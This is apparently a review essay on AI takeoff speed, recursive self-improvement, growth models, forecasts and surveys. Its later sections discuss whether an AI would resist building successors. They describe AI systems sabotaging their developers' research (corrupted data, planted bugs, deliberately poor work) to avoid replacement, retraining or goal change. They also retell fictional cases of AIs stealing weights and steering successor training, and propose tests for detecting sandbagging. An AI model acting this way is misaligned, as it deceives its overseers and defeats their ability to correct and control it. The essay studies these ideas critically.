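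Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also sees no sign of acceleration, whereas Chan and colleagues report that the time horizons METR measures used to double about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Larger budgets or better training methods could explain this speedup, so it doesn't show that AI systems caused it.

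Results from 2026 have weakened his claim that people do all the important work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. The loop has also closed in small ways. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, which runs on language models, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

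But a 1% saving is far from open-ended self-improvement, and no result so far refutes his central claim. Refuting it would require AI systems to build several successors in a row, each better at AI research than the last, without people choosing the direction or adding chips. The gains would also have to hold steady or grow from one generation to the next.

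## How long the transition might take

Takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence. Forecasters call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, but they disagree on the cutoffs. Some would call a two-year takeoff fast, while others would call it moderate.

Takeoff speed is separate from the date of AGI. If AGI arrived in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050, AGI would come early but the takeoff would be slow. If AGI arrived in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, people would have longer to prepare for AGI but only a year to adjust to it before superintelligence arrived.

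Society might also feel the effects long after the systems exist, because a company could use its best models only for its own research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors, while the most common reason for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

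### The older dispute

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, predicted that at some point an AI system would probably become far more capable within weeks or even hours. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

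The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, but he defined "slow" by the effect on the economy. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At present it takes more than 20 years to double, and even a slow takeoff by this definition would be faster than any growth in history. He reasoned that before anyone built an AI system capable of explosive self-improvement, somebody would build a slightly worse one, which would already have large effects.

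The two sides disagreed partly because they defined takeoff speed differently. A takeoff of two years is moderate in Bostrom's terms, and it could be slow in Christiano's if the economy had already sped up enough beforehand. But they also disagreed about the loop. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of all others, while Christiano expected many smaller improvements that competitors could match.

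### Four kinds of growth

Words like "explosive" can describe several curves. If the capability of AI systems rises by the same amount every year, growth is linear. If a system that is twice as capable also improves twice as fast, growth is exponential, like savings with compound interest. If it improves more than twice as fast, growth is faster than exponential.

Economists usually describe all these cases with one equation:

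dA/dt = k·A^p

Growth is linear when p is 0 and exponential when p is 1. When p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, p equals 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. This is why their example fits infinitely many doublings into 19 months.

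With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A·log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of its number of colleagues.

Such cases are rare as long as improvement is continuous. Squaring the logarithm in that equation is enough to restore the asymptote. Ord's more important argument is that AI systems don't improve continuously.

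### Why generation time matters

Somebody has to design, train and test a better AI system before it can contribute to research on the next one. Generation time is how long one full cycle of this process takes. Ord therefore tracks both generation time and how much each generation adds to A.

The table shows five simple cases. In each, A starts at 1.

| Generation time | Gain per generation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
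|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | adds 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 months | doubles A | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 months | multiplies A by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on | 8 | 1,024 | about 2 million |
| 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on | adds 1 | infinite | – | – |
| the same, but never less than 1 month | doubles A | 16 | 65,536 | about 270 million |

The first two rows show linear and exponential growth. In the third, growth is faster than exponential, but A is still finite after three years because only six generations fit into that time, and each adds a finite amount. In the fourth, each generation adds very little, yet A passes every finite level before the year is over, because the generations take 6, 3, 1.5, … months, which add up to 12 months, so infinitely many fit into the year.

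Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any given period. Even enormous gains per generation can't produce an asymptote in that case.

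The economic models leave out generation time, the time it takes to develop each new system, because they treat the benefits of a better system as instantaneous. When Ord includes it, he finds that an asymptote is much harder to reach, and that strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

He also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making technology takes decades, and better pre-training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the improvements would probably run out quickly.

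Ord's own sketch of an intelligence explosion resembles the last row of the table. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. AI systems then shorten the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. When generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as A approaches some limit.

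None of the people who use these models seem to expect infinite capability, but it still matters whether the equations have an asymptote. The time needed to produce each new generation could slow a takeoff long before any physical limit does. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes half a month, while a training run can take three months. If every improvement required a new training run, each generation would have to bring six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, to keep that pace. Post-training could avoid some of this delay.

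A takeoff without an asymptote could still be very fast. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace, even if the growth curve kept the same shape.

Ord warns that a short record of progress isn't enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be finite at every date, though many people would take the first three months for the start of a vertical asymptote. To tell the difference, researchers would also need to know how far generation time could still fall.

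### A reproduction number for AI

Even without an asymptote, it matters whether the loop strengthens itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a measure similar to the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For AI development, the number is

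R = χ·a / σ

- a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ (sigma) is how much harder further research becomes after the same gain.

Suppose one step in capability could make research 15% more productive, but slow testing and other bottlenecks leave only 60% of the benefit. Research then becomes 9% more productive. If the same step also makes further progress 6% harder, R, the ratio of the two, is 9/6, or 1.5, and each improvement leads to a larger one. If it makes progress 12% harder, R is 0.75 and each improvement leads to a smaller one.

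Like the condition Cunningham and colleagues derived, this one compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. Burtsev adds a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement and its effect on later research, so the effect can multiply by R only about once per delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers or chips a company adds.

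R shows whether a small improvement made today will grow or fade over the next few generations, whereas Ord's conditions determine whether capability would become infinite, which depends on the whole future of the loop. With a fixed delay, R can be above 1 even though an asymptote is impossible. R can also rise above 1 and later fall below it as research gets harder.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more chips make progress faster without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. R could also pass 1 before anyone noticed, because the acceleration would be slight at first.

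To show how R affects takeoff, Burtsev simulated several scenarios that differ only in a. He placed AGI halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The delay was half a year. The values of R at AGI follow from his formula.

| Strength of feedback (a) | R when AGI arrives | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
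| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, and Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match an expert survey. The 72 years that follow depend on his assumption that research gets steeply harder as AI approaches a fixed limit, but a new paradigm could move that limit.

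The pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. The strongest feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five but the length of the takeoff by a factor of 160, because the effects of feedback compound. So two people could disagree by only a few years about when AGI will arrive but by decades about when superintelligence will. Feedback can also greatly shorten the takeoff when R is below 1. With a at 3, R is briefly just above 1 but has fallen back to 0.74 by the time AGI arrives. The takeoff still lasts only about 12 years instead of 72.

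Several companies could also have a self-sustaining loop together when none has one alone. Suppose there are two, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.4 at its rival, which copies the idea. Each company's own R is 0.7, but for the two together it is 1.1. In another set of scenarios, Burtsev compared an open research community with rival blocs that put more effort into research but shared less. The rival blocs reached AGI slightly sooner, after 9 years instead of 9.75, but their takeoff took 4.5 years instead of 2.8.

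### Forecasts from automated coding to superintelligence

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that automated AI researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms, an efficiency gain of about 100,000-fold or 17 doublings, into a year or less. In Chan and colleagues' example, 17 doublings would take about 19 months, which is not far from his estimate, but the last doubling would take only about two days. Progress this fast would therefore require either very short generation times or generations that each bring many doublings.

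The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Their first milestone is an automated coder rather than AGI as defined here. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Next comes an AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the group defines by comparison with individuals. The gap between the AI and the best humans has to be twice as large as the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

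AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path between these milestones. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the company then runs short of compute for them. After that, progress depends most on the AI systems' research taste. In the fastest simulations, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and AI advances from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and reaching superintelligence requires more compute.

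With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The three-year estimate rose more because hardware takes longer than software to affect progress.

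In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years for the transition and about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more. In the same interview, his median dates were 2032 for an automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, which might suggest a gap of four years rather than two.

Both figures can be right, because the difference between two median dates is not the same as the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

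| Future | Automated coder | Expert-level AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2030 and 2033, are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore make a forecaster's expected takeoff look much slower than it is.

The interview came out in August 2026, but the dates it gives predate the group's spring forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median for an automated coder to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both had lowered their estimates of how long METR's time horizons take to double, and Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

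AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the summer, relies more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.2 today, the same calculation would give 33 months, so even a large error in the estimate of current uplift would shift the date by only about a year, provided the doubling time is right.

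The summer update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. The group's earlier model, much like the economic models that Ord criticises, let each software improvement take effect without allowing time to train a new AI system with it. Adding this delay made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted for other gaps in the model. He thought the step from an automated coder to expert-level AI was quite unlikely to take more than five years, because hardware research would be automated. He therefore gave each simulation an equal chance of capping this step at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model omits research steps that nobody can speed up. These limits are sensible, but they come from his judgment rather than from the model.

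All the group's forecasts now assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. A law that slowed development would make takeoff longer without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. The group's earlier model had effectively assumed that software research doesn't get harder over time. Correcting this was one of several changes in December 2025 that pushed the predicted date of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder, three to five years later. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on takeoff speed than on the date of an automated coder, and he did not expect much evidence about takeoff within the following year.

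### What surveys and interviews add

Large surveys mostly ask about the date of AGI. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median respondent to its regular survey of AI experts expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Burtsev reports that the survey covered 205 experts and that the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2039 to 2065. He also cites the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which 2,778 researchers put the date of "high-level machine intelligence" at 2047.

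Neither result is a forecast of takeoff speed. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may think superintelligence will follow within a year or not for a century.

Field and colleagues asked more directly about the loop. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and others had published on self-improving AI, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

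The participants largely agreed on the early stages. Seventeen described AI that first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally does research on its own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought having ideas would be harder to automate.

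In a study of 25 people, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot. Company researchers may know more, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

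The interviews are also more than a year old. Participants who used time horizons as a guide described systems that could do tasks of one or two hours. METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model.

### Definitions and real disagreements

Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for their participants as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But if each improvement of a given percentage comes sooner than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Participants who expected exponential growth and those who expected something faster could both have accepted the definition.

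Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A vertical asymptote is harder to create or remove by changing the scale, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. Even so, some measures can become infinite without infinite intelligence. Ord points out that METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model completed every task of the kinds METR tests.

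Estimates also depend on when takeoff is taken to start and end. A system might match the median person on most tasks before or after it replaced every programmer at an AI company, so Lifland's two years could begin before or after AGI. They could also end before superintelligence as defined here, which requires outperforming large groups of experts. The same beliefs about AI progress could therefore give a different number for the time from AGI to superintelligence.

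Other disagreements would remain even if everybody used the same definitions. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff tends to be fast when the first automated coder arrives early. Kokotajlo doubts this. He suspects that takeoff might be extremely fast if the first automated coder arrives late, because companies will have built up far more computing power.

The largest disagreement is about whether better judgment can make up for scarce compute. If it can't, companies have to wait for more chips, and takeoff probably lasts years. Lifland thinks the most important unknown for a fast takeoff is how quickly research taste improves, and said in the podcast that almost nobody had studied this publicly.

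An evaluation by P-Zero Research has since led AI Futures Project forecasters to expect research taste to improve somewhat faster. In the evaluation's preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. It is still unclear whether this skill carries over to choosing a research programme.

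## Whether an AGI would want to build a more capable successor

An AI system with goals of its own might have a reason not to build a more capable successor, since a successor with different goals could replace it or work against it. Forecasts of takeoff, however, usually assume that AI systems will build more capable successors as soon as they can.

An AI system can "want" something without having feelings. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it chooses moves that lead to winning, and the arguments on both sides require only this sense of the word.

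### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He reasoned in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything a system does afterwards, whatever its goal. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement with technical barriers, because a system that could not change its own code might build another agent to run the improved version for it.

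Omohundro also saw a danger for the system itself, because an accidental change to its goals would affect its whole future. If an agent that loved books came to want to burn them, it would work against what it had originally cared about. He therefore expected AI systems to study themselves and clarify their goals before changing themselves.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise expects many kinds of agent to seek more intelligence, but he lists exceptions. Intelligence takes time and resources to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. An agent may also stop needing intelligence it already has, as when a sea squirt larva attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its brain. He expects a rational agent to value extra intelligence very highly in at least one special case, when its goals are open-ended and it could become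 the first superintelligence and shape the future.

Agents also have a reason to keep their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But this depends on how the agent judges the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention the possibility that a highly intelligent system might change its goals to something easier. Suppose a system meant to cure a disease could rewrite its goal as "count to ten". The change is a disaster if the system judges it by its present goal, but an easy success if the system judges it by whatever goal it will have afterwards. Only a system that judges by its present goal has a reason to worry about a successor's goals.

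### Salib's case for holding back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the standard view overlooks how strong this worry would be. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), first posted in 2023, takes the usual argument that superhuman AI endangers people and applies it to AI systems.

A more capable successor may not share its maker's goals, which would give it a reason to take resources the maker needs, or to destroy the maker before the maker can interfere. An AI system good enough at AI research to build a successor could work this out, and would then have the same reason as people to hold back until it knew how to align the successor. In Salib's example, an AI system that makes paper clips builds a more capable one to collect steel, and the new system starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on.

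An AGI could try to copy its own goals into its successor by reusing the objective function its developers trained it with, a formula that scores behaviour. But a system can learn a goal that merely happened to accompany high scores in training. Salib describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them always helped it earn rewards. When researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

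If the paper clip system had learned to value bending metal, a successor trained with the same formula might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient, and learn to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips, but its maker would consider it a failure. The maker could not just copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret. Better methods might pass goals on reliably, but Salib's argument requires only that the maker cannot be confident of success.

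The economist Joshua Gans made a similar case earlier using formal models. Salib notes that Gans assumed AI systems could improve themselves only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and also assumed they could not solve alignment. Salib's argument does not depend on either assumption.

However, an AI system might still think the risk worth taking. Suppose a successor with the same goals would achieve G times as much as its maker could alone, while one with different goals would achieve nothing the maker values. If p is the probability that the successor shares the maker's goals, building it is worthwhile when

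p × G > 1, or p > 1/G.

A system that only has to keep one factory running has little to gain from a more capable successor. If G is 1.05, it should build one only if it is more than 95% sure the successor would share its goals. For a system that wants to make as many paper clips as possible, G might be 1,000, and a probability just above 0.1% would be enough.

But the system could wait. Suppose G is 1,000, p is 50% today, and a year of alignment research would raise it to 90%. Building now is worth 500 and building next year is worth 900, so waiting is better unless the system has more than a 44% chance of losing its position during the year. This makes Salib's argument more convincing as a reason for delay than as a reason never to build a successor. Salib likewise expects progress to plateau once AI systems are about as capable as an average person, until somebody solves alignment, at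 least if the AI systems get to decide.

### Modifying itself instead

Salib thinks an AI system that retrained itself instead of building a separate successor would face the same problem, because it should care whether the result will pursue its present goals, whether or not the result counts as the same individual. Bostrom similarly argues that for software agents that can copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds, keeping the same goals may be a key part of survival.

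If its goals do carry over to its successor, an AI system may not mind being replaced. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case, in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control.

Salib also published a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One reader suggested that a system could change itself in small steps, check each one and return to a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that a version with new goals would want to protect them and so refuse to go back.

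This is a good reply if the system modifies its only running copy. But the original could stay in charge, test the modified version in isolation, and then decide whether to keep the change. Like human developers, it would still face the risk that a capable system would behave well only until the test was over.

### Faster hardware and more copies

A system could become more capable without changing its weights. Readers of the shorter version suggested faster processors, more memory, a built-in calculator or search engine, and AI tools that do specific jobs. Salib agreed that some upgrades are less risky, but expected them to bring smaller gains.

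Salib doesn't think speeding up or copying an AGI is entirely safe either. He cites Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs many times faster than the original, which would find the physical world extremely slow and might develop different priorities. Copies start out with the same goals as the original, but they can still become rivals. If the original wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to maximise the amount that it, rather than the others, bends. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended.

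These risks seem easier to manage than those of a new model. One reader proposed that copies delete themselves after a short time or once they finish a set task, and that they not be allowed to copy themselves. Their goals would then have little time to drift. Developers could also reward copies for a joint result, so that they learn to care about more than their own share.

Salib himself warns that people could create something like a superintelligence by letting millions of copies of a human-level AI coordinate freely. If he is right, a cautious system could become far more capable without retraining anything.

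### Simple goals

A system with a simple goal would have less reason to avoid building a more capable successor. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI system whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. The sand counter could state its goal exactly and might be able to check that a successor shared it. A system with a complicated mixture of learned preferences might not know them well enough to describe them.

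If two systems are equally capable, the one with the simpler goal could therefore improve itself sooner. This would be bad for people, because a simple goal leaves out most of what they care about.

Current training methods don't seem likely to produce goals that simple. Salib doubts that the goals AI systems learn would even look coherent to people. But a system with complicated goals might not have to pass them on. It could give its successor the single goal of protecting or obeying its maker. People want to do much the same with AI systems but so far have no reliable way to do it.

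### Whether caution comes before ability

An AI system will hold back from building a more capable successor only if it notices the risk in time. Salib considers three abilities: noticing the risk, building something more capable, and aligning what it builds. These abilities could emerge in six orders, which lead to four kinds of behaviour.

| Order of abilities | What the system does |
|---|---|
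| Notices the risk first | Waits until it can both build a successor and align it |
| Can build, then notices the risk, then can align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses |
| Can build, then can align, then notices the risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| Can align first | Improves itself as soon as it can build |

Salib expects the first row because noticing the risk seems easiest. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. A system that deliberately improves itself must also know that it has goals and that a more capable version might pursue them in unexpected ways, and it needs to know little else to see the danger.

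The case in the last row looks the most dangerous for people, since an AI system that didn't share their goals could improve itself without hesitating. But Salib argues that this case would be likely only if alignment were easier than AI research, in which case people would probably solve alignment soon.

The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the related point that if people find alignment easy, AI systems may too. Their first step might be to build successors only slightly more capable than themselves, a problem similar to the one people face now. This is encouraging if the AI systems share people's goals, but it gives them less reason to delay building successors if they don't.

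Greater ability might not bring greater caution if a system is narrow. Such a system could be superb at AI research without understanding itself, just as a chess program can be superhuman without knowing that it is a program. Salib considers this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement because people would be directing the work.

The other problem is that a system can understand an argument without acting on it. Salib reported that GPT-4 could readily explain why a more capable AI system might threaten a less capable one, although it was not yet very good at AI research. Models have since become much better at research, so the two abilities have appeared in the order he predicted. But Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI R&D, so understanding the risk has not stopped it from doing the work. Today's models may have no stable goals to protect, or they may expect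 their successors to share their goals. Either explanation would fit Salib's theory, but the plateau he predicted requires systems that have stable goals and act on them.

### Rivals

People understand the risks of superhuman AI and keep developing it, partly because they expect their competitors to do so anyway. An AI system could be in the same position, though Salib thinks AI systems might find it easier to agree to stop, in part because there might be very few of them at first. They could also show one another their code to prove their intentions, and exact copies could predict each other's actions. He adds that the situation may be more like a stag hunt than an arms race. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

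Showing code proves little if nobody can interpret it, as Salib acknowledges. A bigger problem is that companies would keep training new models. To stop them, the AI systems would have to interfere with human research, and Salib suggests that they might corrupt data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce misleading results. They would also have another motive to do so, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. One reader doubted that this would be stable. The sabotage would have to keep working at every company, and a single failure could produce the more capable system it was meant to prevent.

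The threat of replacement can also be a reason to build a successor. Suppose a system that builds nothing has a probability q of losing its place to a system with different goals, and that building its own successor would prevent this. The condition for building then becomes

p > (1 − q)/G.

If G is 2 and nobody threatens to replace the system, it should build a successor only if p is above 50%. If q is 90%, p only needs to be above 5%. So a system that expected to be replaced could rationally either sabotage the replacement or build its own successor, depending on which was more likely to succeed.

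### When developers give the orders

In practice, developers decide whether to build a successor, contrary to the assumption so far that the AI system does. They don't even need a model's agreement to retrain it, because they can run the training algorithm on its weights.

The best reply to Salib is that, even if he is right about what an AI system would want, progress would slow down only if the system refused to help or did the work badly. If a model refused openly, the developer would notice and could retrain it or use another one. Salib knows that people could push AI past human level themselves, and says doing so would waste the chance to solve alignment first.

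Deliberately poor work is harder to detect, because research often fails anyway. A model could ignore promising ideas, report that a good method had failed or put small mistakes in the code for an experiment. Salib presents this kind of sabotage as a way AI systems might save people from superintelligence. But a developer whose models secretly sabotaged its research would have lost control of them, and could not trust their work on alignment either.

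A third possibility is that the system does the research well and uses its position to influence the successor's goals. Once the developer has decided to replace a model, the model cannot avoid replacement by withholding effort. It loses nothing by trying to pass on its goals, unless it expects the developer to catch it.

Reluctance to build a successor would not always be a sign of misalignment, because a system that shared its developers' goals might hold back for their sake and tell them so.

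### Agent-4 and Sable

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional company called OpenBrain tells its model Agent-4 to build a more capable Agent-5 that follows the company's written specification. Agent-4 has its own goals and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead. The company finds evidence of this, and the story splits into two endings. In the ending where the company continues anyway, Agent-4 succeeds. Its own drives are complicated, but it gives Agent-5 one comparatively simple aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

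The other story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI system called Sable steals its own weights from the company Galvanic and tries to improve itself. It finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them, so it waits.

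While it waits, Sable secretly replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release with one of its own design. It corrupts training runs at rival companies, and it builds a specialist in biomedicine that is smarter than itself in that field but has to follow orders. The specialist designs a virus that kills much of humanity. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. That version improves itself again, and Sable soon becomes a superintelligence.

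Sable behaves almost exactly as Salib predicts. It recognises the risk, holds back, sabotages competing research and improves itself only after it has solved alignment. Salib considers this delay relatively safe because it gives people time to solve alignment first, but in the book it gives Sable time to take over. Salib accepts that AI systems could be very dangerous without being superintelligent, so the two accounts disagree mainly about what a system could do while it waited.

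Agent-4 and Sable act differently partly because their situations differ. Agent-4 works for a company that has ordered a successor, so if it did nothing, the company would eventually build one without it. Sable has escaped, and nobody can make it improve itself. Before it escaped from Galvanic, Sable too influenced its successors, by repeating certain thoughts while solving mathematical problems so that the company's next round of training would strengthen those thoughts.

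Neither story is evidence about what real systems will do. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable would have reached superintelligence easily if Galvanic had simply told it to improve itself as much as possible. So even in their view, an AI system's caution might not delay superintelligence if its developer were in a hurry.

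### What would count as evidence

Models' statements about their successors are weak evidence, because the models have learned from text that includes these arguments. Their behaviour would be more informative. In 2024, researchers observed models reasoning about how to stop their developers from retraining them with different goals. This suggests that some models may act to protect their goals, but not that they would refuse to work on a successor.

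A developer could test this by giving a model the same research tasks under different descriptions. It could tell some copies that their work would help train a successor with the same goals, others that the successor would have different goals, and the rest that the work had nothing to do with AI models. If Salib is right, the model should do worse when it expects a successor with different goals. Suppose it solved only 40% of the tasks in that case and 60% in the other two. If the difference held up across many tasks, it would be strong evidence that the model was holding back.

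Developers could also check whether a system is deliberately underperforming by adding random noise to its computations. Noise normally makes performance worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted the system's attempt to underperform. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers try this on Agent-4 and find that its work on some alignment tasks gets better.

To detect a model that behaved like Agent-4, developers would have to examine what it put into its successor. They could ask the model to select training data according to a written specification, then check whether the successor had picked up traits of the old model that the specification didn't call for. A single match might be an accident, since models can pass on their habits unintentionally. It would be more worrying if the traits carried over more strongly when the old model believed nobody would check.

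The standard view predicts that agents will seek improvement without being told to. A developer could test this by giving agents an unrelated task and spare computing power, then recording whether they used the spare power to improve their own tools, run more copies of themselves or train a new model. Salib's account would fit best if agents readily improved their tools and ran more copies but avoided training a new model.

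Any of these tests could fail if the model recognised it as a test. GPT-6.2 Astra already shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so equally good work in every condition would be reassuring only if the developer had good reason to think the model believed what it was told.

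## Whether a successor keeps the goals it was meant to have

An AI system that wants a more capable successor to share its goals faces what elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, call the successor alignment problem. Salib expects this problem to make cautious AI systems hold back from building successors, but a developer can order one to be built before anyone has solved it.

A perfect method for passing goals on to a successor would help people only if the first system was aligned, because it would preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one.

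### A machine that proves before it changes

The strictest way to keep a goal is to allow only changes that are proven to serve it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. One part interacts with the world, and may do so quite badly at first. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the available information about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

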